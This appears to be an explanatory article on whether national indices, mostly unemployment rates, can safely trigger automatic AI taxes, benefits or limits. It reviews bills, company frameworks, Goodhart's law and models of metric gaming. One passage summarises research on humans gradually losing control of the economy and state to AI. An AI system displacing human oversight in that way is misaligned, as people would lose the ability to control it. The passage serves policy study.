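# Whether national governance and wellbeing indices can safely trigger AI policy

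## What indices, thresholds and automatic triggers are

A social indicator is a number that represents a condition of society, such as the unemployment rate or a corruption score. Governments, international bodies and research groups publish hundreds of them, mostly as information. A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that changes a policy when an indicator reaches a stated level, called the threshold. For example, a trigger might extend unemployment benefits when unemployment passes 8 per cent, without a new decision by a minister or parliament. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would tie rules, taxes or support programmes to national statistics in this way. Whether that is safe depends on what happens to a statistic once money or permission is tied to it, which in turn depends a good deal on who produces the statistic and how.

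### Four families of measure

Official statistics come from national statistical offices, which belong to the state even where the law protects their independence. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one, and most countries estimate it from a household survey. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a period. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality. It is the average income gap between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income, so it is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns everything. Many countries publish unemployment and GDP figures monthly or quarterly, which suits a trigger, but the people who compute them work for the government whose policy the trigger would change.

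Expert-coded indices rely on country specialists to judge things that no office counts, such as whether courts are independent or elections are fair. The largest is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project whose institute is in Gothenburg. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of more than 5,000 experts, about 85 per cent of them academics. The project aims to have five experts answer each question for each country and year, at least three of them nationals or permanent residents of the country, and it excludes people close to political parties or senior officials. Because experts who agree on the facts can still differ on what counts as "high" repression, V-Dem has some of them rate a second country and invites all of them to rate invented cases. A statistical model uses these answers to put the experts' ratings on a common scale. V-Dem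 says its latest release scores 179 countries for 2025.

Freedom House, an American watchdog organisation, relies more on discussion. Its outside analysts assess 195 countries and 13 territories using news, reports, field research and local contacts. Advisers then vet the conclusions, and Freedom House describes the result as a consensus of analysts, advisers and staff.

A third family consists of aggregates, whose publishers collect little or no data themselves. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* how the World Bank combines 35 outside sources, from household surveys to commercial firms' ratings, into scores on six dimensions of governance for over 200 economies. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* puts up to 13 sources from 12 institutions on one scale and averages them. It includes a country only if at least three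 of the sources cover it. The 13 sources include V-Dem and Freedom House's *Nations in Transit*, whose final edition, in 2024, covers the events of 2023. An aggregate can therefore contain errors from an expert-coded index, as well as outdated information.

The Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is also an aggregate, but of statistics instead of opinions. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head, using data from UN agencies, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and household surveys. National statistical offices produce much of the underlying data. The index also changes slowly. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the global index rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. UNDP published that figure in December 2026, so a trigger tied to the index would have acted on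 conditions a year old.

Wellbeing surveys ask people how their lives are going. The World Happiness Report, an annual ranking, uses one question from the polling company Gallup. Each year Gallup asks about 1,000 people in most countries to picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and to say which step they are on. The report's editors prefer this question to composite indices because the variables and weights in an index reflect the interests of the team that builds it. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?*, a 2025 paper, objects that researchers had not established with current global data that such questions are comparable across countries. The ranking pools three years of answers to reduce sampling error, so if a country's average falls by 0.6 in one year, its published score at first falls by only about 0.2.

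### How a composite index turns facts into one score

A composite index is a single score that comes from scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The HDI shows the steps. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) fix a minimum and a maximum for each indicator and rescale with

scaled value = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The limits for life expectancy are 20 and 85 years, so Benin's 60.8 years give a score of (60.8 − 20)/(85 − 20), or 0.628. Benin scores 0.396 on education and 0.550 on income, which is measured on a logarithmic scale. UNDP multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which gives 0.515.

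Each of these steps involves a choice, and the effect of that choice is easiest to see with weights. For example, an index might compare two imaginary countries, Arden and Belmar, on the share of adults in work, life expectancy, and a score for clean government. The scaling limits are in brackets.

| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in work (40 to 80%) | 76%, scaled 0.90 | 60%, scaled 0.50 |
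| Life expectancy (60 to 85 years) | 75, scaled 0.60 | 80, scaled 0.80 |
| Clean government (0 to 100) | 40, scaled 0.40 | 70, scaled 0.70 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Index with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ | 0.700 | 0.625 |

Belmar scores higher than Arden with equal weights, but Arden scores higher when work gets half the weight. If a fund paid out to any country scoring below 0.65, the money would go to Arden under equal weights and to Belmar under the other weights, even though living conditions had not changed in either country.

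The weights also determine how much of a gain in one indicator equals a gain in another. In the last row, raising the share of adults in work by four percentage points adds 0.05 to the index, the same as raising the clean government score by 20 points. A government that cares more about its score than about the conditions being measured will look for whichever indicator is easiest to change.

Defenders of composite indices reply that such reversals are rare in practice, because countries that score well on one component tend to score well on the others. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index provides evidence for this. Half of its score is a weighted average of five components, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The other half is the product of all five, so one weak component lowers that whole half. When Coppedge and colleagues tried several other formulas, the results correlated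 with the official index at 0.94 to 0.99.

That is much more reassuring for rankings than for thresholds, because the same comparison showed that the formulas differ mainly in their average level. A country with 0.8 on all five components gets 0.80 from the weighted average, 0.33 from the product and 0.56 from the official mixture. V-Dem researchers treat a score above roughly 0.5 as a minimal electoral democracy. The weighted average and the official mixture put this country above that line and the product puts it well below, even if all three would give it the same rank.

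### Thresholds and the uses of an index

Several publishers already set thresholds on their own indices. UNDP classes human development as "very high" at an index value of 0.800 or above. It derived the cut-off from the spread of the component indicators across countries in 2004–2013, so reaching 0.800 doesn't mark any particular change in people's lives. Governments and newspapers still care about it. When China's index came out at 0.813 for 2025, the state-run *Global Times* ran a report headlined *China enters very high human development group* (Shen, 2026).

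In that case, only prestige was at stake. It helps to distinguish three uses of an index, because some need a much more reliable number than others.

The mildest use of an index is to inform. Jiang and colleagues describe the World Bank's governance scores as an early signal of where a closer look may be worthwhile, and advise against using them to judge particular reforms.

An index can also shame governments or help them attract investors. *Doing Business*, the World Bank's ranking of business regulation, worked like this from 2003 until its 2020 edition. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the ranking's makers openly encouraged countries to compete, meant donors to base aid on the data, and counted 2,960 improvements in regulation across 184 economies over about a decade. Many governments adopted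 a better rank as an official target. The count is weak evidence that life became easier for businesses, but it suggests that reactivity, the tendency of people and institutions to change their behaviour because somebody is measuring them, can be strong even when almost none of the consequences are automatic.

The third use of an index is as a trigger. A donor who sees a suspicious score can call the embassy, read the press and wait a year before acting. A trigger removes that discretion so that the policy takes effect on time and lobbyists can't talk a minister out of it, although they can still try to influence the score.

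### Who gains from a wrong number

The direction of the pressure depends on the type of trigger.

A restriction trigger tightens limits on AI when a social indicator worsens. For example, a rule might halt new automated call centres once unemployment passes a set rate. AI companies and their customers gain if unemployment looks lower than it is. The government usually does too, because it wants both the investment and the good news. Workers whose jobs the limit protects, and perhaps some rival firms, gain if unemployment looks higher, but they rarely have any access to the statistics. The errors will therefore probably lean towards missed alarms, where the trigger fails to act even though unemployment has passed the set rate.

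A support trigger starts or increases payments, or the taxes that fund them, when an indicator worsens. Recipients gain if the reported figure is worse than the truth, while the finance ministry and those who pay the tax gain if it is better. The likely direction of error depends largely on whether the body that reports the figure also funds the payments. A region that reports its own unemployment to a national fund gains by overstating it, so the likely error is a false alarm, in which the trigger acts when the condition is absent.

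An eligibility test gives a country access to something, such as aid or advanced technology, only if its score is high enough. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, selects partner countries partly this way. The applicant government gains from looking better than it is. A score that is too low helps only competing applicants or a donor with a tight budget.

How the consequence varies with the indicator also matters. In a cliff, the full consequence takes effect at a single threshold, so a tenth of a percentage point can determine whether it applies to a country near the threshold but makes no difference to a country far from it. In a graduated schedule, the consequence grows with the indicator, so a small distortion produces only a small gain.

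### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings from the 1970s dominate discussion of this problem. One comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In *Problems of monetary management*, Goodhart (1975) looked back at the system of monetary control that the British authorities had introduced in 1971, whose operation he called "troublesome and at times unhappy". His law, as Steele (1999) gives it in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, is that "any observed statistical regularity" (a stable link between interest rates and the demand for money, for instance) "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele adds that the regularity may be genuine, but it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and policy changes those institutions. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe that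 later writers have extended the law well beyond this claim.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, was thinking of social programmes when he proposed his law in 1976. It says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes further than Goodhart's law, which predicts only that a correlation will break and doesn't require anyone to cheat.

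Campbell's best example compared voting figures with census figures in Chicago. People trusted the census and doubted the votes, although the votes had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while almost nothing had depended on the census until recently. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he wanted researchers to find out why two exceptions, the American census and cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to distortion. Both laws describe tendencies, so a designer of triggers needs to know how strong the tendency is for a given number.

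### Five ways to move a score

A score can change while the condition behind it stays the same, and there are five main ways to bring that about.

Gaming means improving a score through lawful acts that do not improve the condition being measured. In an American school experiment in Texarkana, organisers paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to particular test items. Arden's government could do something similar by giving people one-day public jobs in the week of the labour survey.

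Falsification means reporting figures known to be wrong, or changing correct ones. Some American police forces, under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, did not record complaints until they had solved the crimes.

Producer pressure is an attempt by a rated government to influence the organisation that publishes the score. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret mainly for their safety, but Coppedge and colleagues also write that some countries have incentives to try to affect the ratings.

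A change of method can mean new definitions, weights, sources or cut-offs. There are often good reasons for such changes, which makes abuse hard to prove. According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026 Methodology Questions* (2026), since the 2018 edition a country has needed at least 30 points for civil liberties to count as an electoral democracy, in addition to 7 for its electoral process and 20 for political rights. A change like this could make a country lose the label even if its government behaved no differently. In December 2025 the World Bank revised its governance indicators and recalculated every score back to 1996, so a law that sets a threshold on that scale would also have to specify the edition.

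Removing the statistician means dismissing, prosecuting or defunding the people who produce an unwelcome figure. This can influence later figures without anyone falsifying a number, because the successor knows why the post became vacant.

The four families are not equally vulnerable to these problems. Jiang and colleagues argue that perception data are harder to game, because a government cannot raise its score just by changing the few policies an index tracks. That is plausible, though they publish such data themselves, and being harder to game does not protect the data from pressure on their producers. Foreign governments have little influence over official statistics, but the national government appoints the chief statistician, pays the staff and can often rewrite the definitions.

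## Proposals to tie AI policy to social indicators

Nearly every current proposal to tie AI policy to a social indicator comes from the United States and uses the unemployment rate. None is law. Most would create support triggers, which fund benefits, retraining or public jobs as unemployment rises. A few would also slow the rate at which AI replaces workers, but those proposals give officials much more discretion.

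### Bills that follow the unemployment rate

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044, 2026) goes furthest in tying a tax to a statistic. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives with two colleagues on 6 August 2026. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives the starting rates as 2 per cent of the value of a company's tokens (the small units of data in which companies measure AI use) or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. Both rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5 per cent.

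For a company with $10 billion of AI revenue, the revenue tax would start at $300 million. The token tax would exceed that only if the company's tokens were worth more than $15 billion, which could happen if it gave much of its service away. The token tax therefore makes it harder for a company to reduce its tax by charging less than the market price.

According to PRIA's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, published by a service that tracks legislation, the bill's rates depend on U-4, an official measure broader than the headline unemployment rate. U-4 also counts "discouraged" workers, people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year but have stopped because they think there is no work for them. Suppose six people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and nobody is discouraged, so both rates are 6 per cent. If two of the six give up looking, the headline rate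 falls to 4/98, or 4.1 per cent, although nobody has found work. U-4 stays at 6 per cent, but it too drops those two once they have gone a year without looking, so it can understate joblessness in a long slump.

When U-4 is above 5 per cent, the tax rates rise with it according to a formula, which limits the damage from small errors. The institutional arrangements are less reassuring. The new jobs programme would be run by the Department of Labor, which also houses the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the publisher of U-4. The department's programme would grow when U-4 rose, while the AI companies, and probably the White House, would prefer U-4 to be low. These pressures might partly cancel out, but that cannot be relied on.

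PRIA also notes that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Mass unemployment might well qualify. A Treasury Secretary who disliked the tax could then try to suspend it under the same conditions that would otherwise raise it.

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has proposed a trigger for longer unemployment benefits. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with a current standard of up to 26. The draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would also make 26 weeks the minimum in every state by January 2028, whatever the unemployment rate, and have the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits. Full federal funding would give a state government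 good reason to welcome a high unemployment figure, because its residents would receive longer benefits at no cost to its budget.

Part of Wyden's plan needs no national threshold. According to Blake, workers who lose their jobs to technological change could receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Eligibility would depend on why each worker lost their job, so somebody would have to decide in each case whether AI or something else was the cause.

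The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) calls the bill draft legislation, and the bill's text has a blank for its number, though some news reports described it as introduced. It builds on the previous year's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, which had a different sort of trigger. The 2025 bill's national trigger would turn on when the three-month average unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its recent low. Such a rule responds to a change in unemployment rather than its level. It would act at 4 per cent if the recent low was 3.5 per cent, and at 6 per cent if the low was 5.5 per cent.

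A third plan is vaguer about what the trigger would do. In February 2026, Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was preparing a bill to start an automatic "whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 per cent for two quarters. Regulators, policymakers and grant and loan programmes would then have to prioritise the effects of their decisions on employment, but the agencies would still have to decide how to do this. An agency could comply by limiting AI in some industry or by only adding a paragraph on jobs to its paperwork.

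According to the official record, the House referred H.R. 10044 to two committees on introduction. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Other bills address the same fear without a trigger. Osmonbekov describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give Americans shares in the companies. Two House members want a tax credit of up to $2,500 per employee each year for employers that train workers in AI. These measures would apply at any unemployment rate, so they give nobody a reason to tamper with the figure, but they could not expand in a crisis without another vote.

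### What the AI companies have proposed

The most detailed company plan is the three-tier Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in June (Anthropic, 2026). It recommends the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger" because people understand it, governments measure it regularly and it directly reflects the state of the labour market.

At about 5 per cent unemployment, Anthropic would expand publicly seeded investment accounts towards covering all working-age adults and let them hold shares in AI companies. It also suggests training grants and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The headline economic figures in this tier look normal, so in practice these measures are proposals for the present.

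At about 10 per cent, the priority becomes longer unemployment insurance, along with help for the hardest-hit industries and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. Anthropic says it would also support regulations and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers. It insists that such rules apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Of the major current proposals, this is the closest to a trigger for restricting AI itself.

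The last tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks". Anthropic lists possible responses, including a basic income, taxes on AI use and public investment funds, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. The threshold is also imprecise. The official monthly series, which begins in 1948, peaked at 14.8 per cent in April 2020, whereas estimates for 1933 are around 25 per cent. A law would have to choose between these peaks, which differ by about a tenth of the labour force.

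Most of Anthropic's framework is a guide for policymakers, although it uses the word "trigger". The exception is unemployment insurance, which Anthropic favours extending automatically. It says the existing triggers for extended benefits can act late and unevenly. For the other measures, a dedicated government unit would watch for early signals, and officials would judge at each stage whether they needed the next set. They would look at unemployment, underemployment, wages, labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and labour's share of national income.

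That caution is justified because the same unemployment rate can call for opposite policies. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, which calls for temporary help, from a lasting fall in demand for human labour. It warns that some measures suited to the first could make the second worse by tying income more closely to having a job. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls high unemployment the single strongest signal of trouble if growth and unemployment accelerate together. In an ordinary recession, growth falls. A rule that slowed AI whenever unemployment reached 10 per cent would also take effect after a banking crisis, when it might do little for jobs and could hinder recovery.

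OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) proposes first making sure that existing safety-net programmes work at scale, and then defining automatic support, made up of cash, training and wage insurance, that expands "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". That summary names no indicator or number, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the whole collection of ideas as early and exploratory. A threshold for "AI-driven" disruption would also require separating the jobs AI destroys from those lost for other reasons, which is difficult.

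### Triggers that look beyond unemployment

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, proposed a wider set of triggers in his AI Dividend plan during his campaign for the House of Representatives. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes direct payments that would start if AI displaced a meaningful number of workers. Bores' own *AI Is Moving Fast* lists three conditions that could activate the plan: a sustained fall in labour force participation, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or fast productivity growth from AI without matching growth in jobs. The money would go to direct payments, retraining and education, and public bodies that oversee AI.

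These conditions would detect harm that the unemployment rate misses, such as people keeping their jobs for less pay. But Bores's article gives no figures for them, and they are much harder to write into law. For example, the American labour force participation rate peaked at 67.3 per cent in early 2000 and has since stayed well below that, largely because the population has aged. A rule triggered by any sustained fall in participation could have paid out long before modern AI existed.

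Bores's plan for funding the dividend would also adjust automatically, but in a different and arguably better way. The government would hold warrants, which are rights to buy shares in AI companies at a fixed price well above the current one. They would be worth exercising only if the companies became enormously successful. A tax on tokens would likewise raise more as people used more AI. Revenue from both would grow with the industry, without a statistical office having to declare that an indicator had crossed a threshold. A mild weakness is that AI companies could also do very well by making workers more productive, in which case the public would collect money without a crisis to spend it on.

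| Proposal | Indicator and threshold | Consequence | How automatic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | U-4 above 5% | AI tax rises from 2% of token value or 3% of revenue | Automatic, but the Treasury could suspend it in an emergency | Introduced August 2026 |
| Wyden's bill | Unemployment of 8.5% | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | Automatic | Draft, October 2026 |
| Schatz's bill | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Agencies give priority to jobs | Automatic start, with the measures left to agencies | Plan, February 2026 |
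| Anthropic's framework | Unemployment near 5%, near 10% and above historical peaks | More support at each tier, and limits on the pace of displacement from about 10% | Automatic only for unemployment insurance | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| OpenAI's safety nets | "AI-driven disruption", with no figure | More cash, training and wage insurance | Automatic in principle | Exploratory idea, April 2026 |
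| Bores's AI Dividend | Participation, wages or productivity, with no figures | Direct payments, retraining and AI oversight | Automatic in principle | Campaign proposal, April 2026 |

All six plans are about work and income, but the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could also gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state, without anyone seizing power. In its account, these systems have served human interests partly because they depend on human participation, and that dependence weakens if AI supplies the labour, the art and the administration.

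For the economy, the paper proposes tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, it suggests measuring how much widely consumed content AI produces and how common close relationships between people and AI become. Its political measures include AI's role in making policy and the complexity of legislation, since laws that no person can understand are hard for people to control.

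Kulveit and colleagues attach no automatic consequences to any of these numbers. They discuss policies such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions as separate proposals, and they leave where any critical thresholds lie as a question for research. That seems right for now, because most of the measures have no established official series and several depend on unclear definitions. For example, if a manager approves an AI system's recommendation after reading it for ten seconds, it is unclear who made the decision. Much of the data would also have to come from the companies that any consequence would affect.

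### No proposal uses a governance or wellbeing index

No known law, bill or company plan automatically ties AI deployment, licensing or chip exports to a governance or wellbeing index. Nobody in Congress has proposed blocking a model's release because a democracy score fell, or allowing a country to buy chips because its citizens reported high enough life satisfaction.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It sorted the world's countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The rule gave the United States and 18 close allies nearly free access, and kept advanced chips almost entirely from China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most of the remaining countries faced a cap through 2027 equal to roughly 50,000 of the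 leading chips of the time, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies had to comply.

Officials chose the countries based on their own judgment of security ties and the risk that chips would end up in China, without requiring a minimum score. A governance index would have grouped the countries differently. Italy was in the top group and Switzerland in the middle one, although Switzerland scores far better on Transparency International's corruption index.

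With a published index, Switzerland would at least have known what it had to improve, but every other government would also have known which score to raise. A clean civil service doesn't prove that a country's customs officers can stop chip smuggling. With a list based on judgement, a government that wants a better tier has to persuade the US government. That invites lobbying and favouritism, but it gives nobody a reason to manipulate a democracy score.

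Unemployment is the more natural choice for domestic policy, both for the reasons Anthropic gives and because unemployment figures come out monthly, while most governance and wellbeing indices come out once a year.

### The case for deciding in advance

The main argument for a trigger is that it lets people prepare for an event even if they disagree about how likely it is. Economists and AI executives expect very different levels of job loss, and Congress is unlikely to settle the matter. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says governments could waste money on a crisis that never comes or leave workers without help in one that does. It recommends policies that can grow with AI's actual effect on work. Someone who thinks mass unemployment is very unlikely can still accept a payment that starts only if it happens, because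 by their own estimate the payment will almost certainly never have to be made. Bores told Axios that people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down.

Supporters make the same case for H.R. 10044. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), published by Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth says that if Silicon Valley is wrong about replacing millions of jobs, the tax will raise little revenue. This is only partly true, because the tax would apply from the start, even with unemployment at 5 per cent or below, and a company can sell a great deal of AI without putting anyone out of work. Only the rising part of the schedule is therefore insurance, and the 2 and 3 per cent rates are an ordinary tax. Casar wants more than insurance, arguing in The American Prospect that an AI tax should slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs.

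Bores also argues that the opportunity to act will close once a few companies have accumulated great wealth and displaced workers across the economy, because they will then be too powerful for Congress to tax easily. The government can also negotiate for shares more cheaply before the profits arrive. If he is right, waiting for better evidence would improve the policy's design but make it harder to enact. AI billionaires fund political groups that, according to Axios, have spent heavily to defeat Bores, which suggests that his concern is reasonable.

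Automatic rules can also act faster, because they do not need a new majority each time. Congress did create emergency unemployment programmes in March 2020, which Senator Bennet's office (2025) calls vital, but they were temporary and did nothing to prepare the system for the next recession. Automatic rules still respond with a delay. Suppose unemployment jumps from a steady 4 per cent to 4.9 per cent and stays there. Under the national trigger in the 2025 bill, the three-month average would be 4.3 per cent after one month and 4.6 per cent after two, so the rule could act when the second month's figures came out. Schatz's rule would need two full quarters above 5.5 per cent.

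A fast decision also does not guarantee fast payment. Anthropic points out that many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver the pandemic extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. A trigger connected to those systems would avoid delays in Congress but not the delays caused by state software. In some states, new computer systems might help workers more than a better-designed threshold.

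Proponents also expect triggers to make lobbying less effective when a policy is due to take effect. Bores says that his dividend would depend on real-world conditions and "not political discretion". In the United States, a bill can fail in committee, fail in either chamber or be vetoed by the president, so companies that oppose a higher tax normally need to win at only one of those stages. If a trigger is already law, the tax rises unless they can get a new law through all of them, such as one repealing the trigger.

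### The power to choose the threshold

Lobbyists can also exert influence earlier, when the indicator and threshold are being chosen, which weakens that argument. Whoever chooses them can support a tough policy in public while making sure it never takes effect. This might even be easier than opposing the policy openly, since few voters will notice whether a bill about a possible future event sets its threshold at 7 or 10 per cent.

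The choice of unemployment threshold determines which workers get help, as past American rates show. Since 1948 the monthly rate has reached 10 per cent only in 1982–83, in October 2009 and in a few months of 2020. A national threshold of 8.5 per cent would have missed the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, after which unemployment peaked at 7.8 and 6.3 per cent. Schatz's threshold of 5.5 per cent for two quarters would have been met during or after every recession since 1948, whether or not AI was involved.

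The source of the threshold matters because Anthropic, which would accept limits on the pace of displacement at around 10 per cent unemployment, sells the technology that those limits would restrain. The company may sincerely believe that the economy can absorb smaller disruptions without them, and it supports other measures at lower unemployment. But a firm that wanted credit for accepting regulation at little cost would also choose a high threshold, and the proposal alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Osmonbekov reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered questions about whether they supported the proposed AI taxes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from AI use, with no threshold.

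Lawmakers could hide loopholes in a trigger's other terms as well as in its threshold. They could use the headline unemployment rate instead of U-4, require the rate to stay high for a year, count only job losses that employers attribute to AI, or let a minister suspend the rule. OpenAI's and Bores's plans promise thresholds without stating them, which postpones the choice to a time when fewer people may be paying attention.

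Opponents of automatic spending worry about thresholds that are too low. *Democrats' Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration's "Strongest Economy" Claims* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, noted that several Democratic bills would have started paying stimulus benefits immediately under July 2024 conditions. Unemployment was 4.3 per cent that month, and no recession followed that year. A bill's sponsor who wants more generous benefits can choose a sensitive trigger to get the outcome they prefer, as an AI company can by choosing a slow one.

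Defenders of triggers can fairly reply that a threshold in a statute is public, so anyone can compare it with seventy years of data and object before the vote. Private lobbying during a crisis leaves much less to check. This defence works for a single published number with a long history, such as the unemployment rate, but it is much weaker for a new index of AI disruption, which would have no past data for testing the threshold.

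## Models and simulations of what happens to a measure with consequences

Seventy years of unemployment data can show how often a threshold would have triggered a policy, but almost all of those figures come from times when no AI tax or deployment limit depended on them. Economists and computer scientists have built models of what changes once a measure has consequences. The models are too simple to predict how much manipulation a real trigger would attract, but they show which features of a rule encourage it. They also suggest that some errors would occur even if everyone were honest.

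### How a consequence changes what a number means

A statistic's usefulness depends on how people normally behave. For example, people who lose their jobs usually register at a job centre, so a government can estimate job losses from registrations. Suppose a new law pays each region a grant for every registration above a set level. Regional officials now have a reason to sign up people who would not otherwise register, such as students between terms. Registrations rise even though job losses don't, so a minister who interprets the figure in the old way will overestimate job losses. Analysts could work out the new relationship between registrations and job losses, but it would change with the size of the grant.

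Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between a goal and its measure can fail, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional error comes from ordinary noise. In their model, the measured score is the true value plus a random error, and a regulator accepts every case whose score reaches a threshold, as an eligibility test does. Suppose the true quality of government averages 50 across countries with a standard deviation of 10, and an index adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, both normally distributed. A country that scores exactly 70 then has an expected true value of 66, and the chance that its true value is below 70 is about 81 per cent. Many more countries have a true value of 66 than of 74, so a score of 70 is more often a 66 raised by error than a 74 lowered by it. This happens without any manipulation, and no realistic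 index avoids it completely.

How much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. The effect can be strong if very large errors are common enough (specifically, if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values have). Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with a lower true value. An index might behave like this if most of its errors were small but a few governments reported wildly false figures. Those governments would then take most of the top places.

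Extremal error arises when a measure moves outside the range in which researchers observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. American unemployment has rarely passed 10 per cent since 1948, so past data are little help in predicting household incomes if AI pushed the rate to 20 per cent. Many people might be living comfortably on AI dividends, or so many might have stopped looking for work that even 20 per cent seriously understated joblessness. This is a problem for AI triggers, because they are meant for conditions unlike those of the past.

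In causal error, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. Suppose a support trigger pays for full-time training once unemployment reaches 8 per cent. Trainees stop looking for work, so they drop out of the headline rate, as discouraged workers do, and the rate falls. The programme might then switch off even though nobody has found a job or falsified the data.

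Adversarial error involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. Sometimes they take advantage of a rule. For example, an AI company that pays more tax when unemployment is high might encourage its customers to delay lay-offs until after the survey week. The regulator can also create the motive. In one story, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred the snakes to collect the money. The grant for job centre registrations has the same flaw.

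An online post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the original law does not seem to be about regressional error. Both objections are reasonable. Goodhart was describing a relationship that collapsed under a new policy, whereas random error exists before any policy is made. The distinction matters to a designer because better measurement reduces random error but does little to stop a government that wants a false number.

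### Effort moves towards what the index counts

A government can also raise its score honestly and leave people worse off, by neglecting things the score omits. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem for an employer and a worker who has several tasks. The employer sees only noisy signals of the worker's effort and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each signal. The worker divides effort among the tasks to get the largest bonus after subtracting the personal cost of that effort. If the cost depends only on total effort, a higher bonus for one task draws effort away from the others.

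Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to make time for the basic skills in the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the critics can be right, and that the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the tests are objective and teachers respond strongly to money. In general, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for the same time become harder to measure.

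An index score can rise while the public benefit falls. In a simple hypothetical model, a labour ministry has 100 staff. Half find people jobs, which the index counts, and half check that workplaces are safe, which it does not. The public benefit is the square root of the product of the two staff numbers, so each kind of work is worth little without the other. The equal split gives a benefit of 50. If a reward tied to the index leads the ministry to move 30 inspectors into job placement, the split becomes 80 and 20. Job placement work grows by 60 per cent, but the benefit falls to 40.

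The Human Development Index is open to a similar problem because it counts years of schooling, not what pupils learn. If access to AI chips depended on the index, a government could raise its score by keeping teenagers in overcrowded classrooms for another year.

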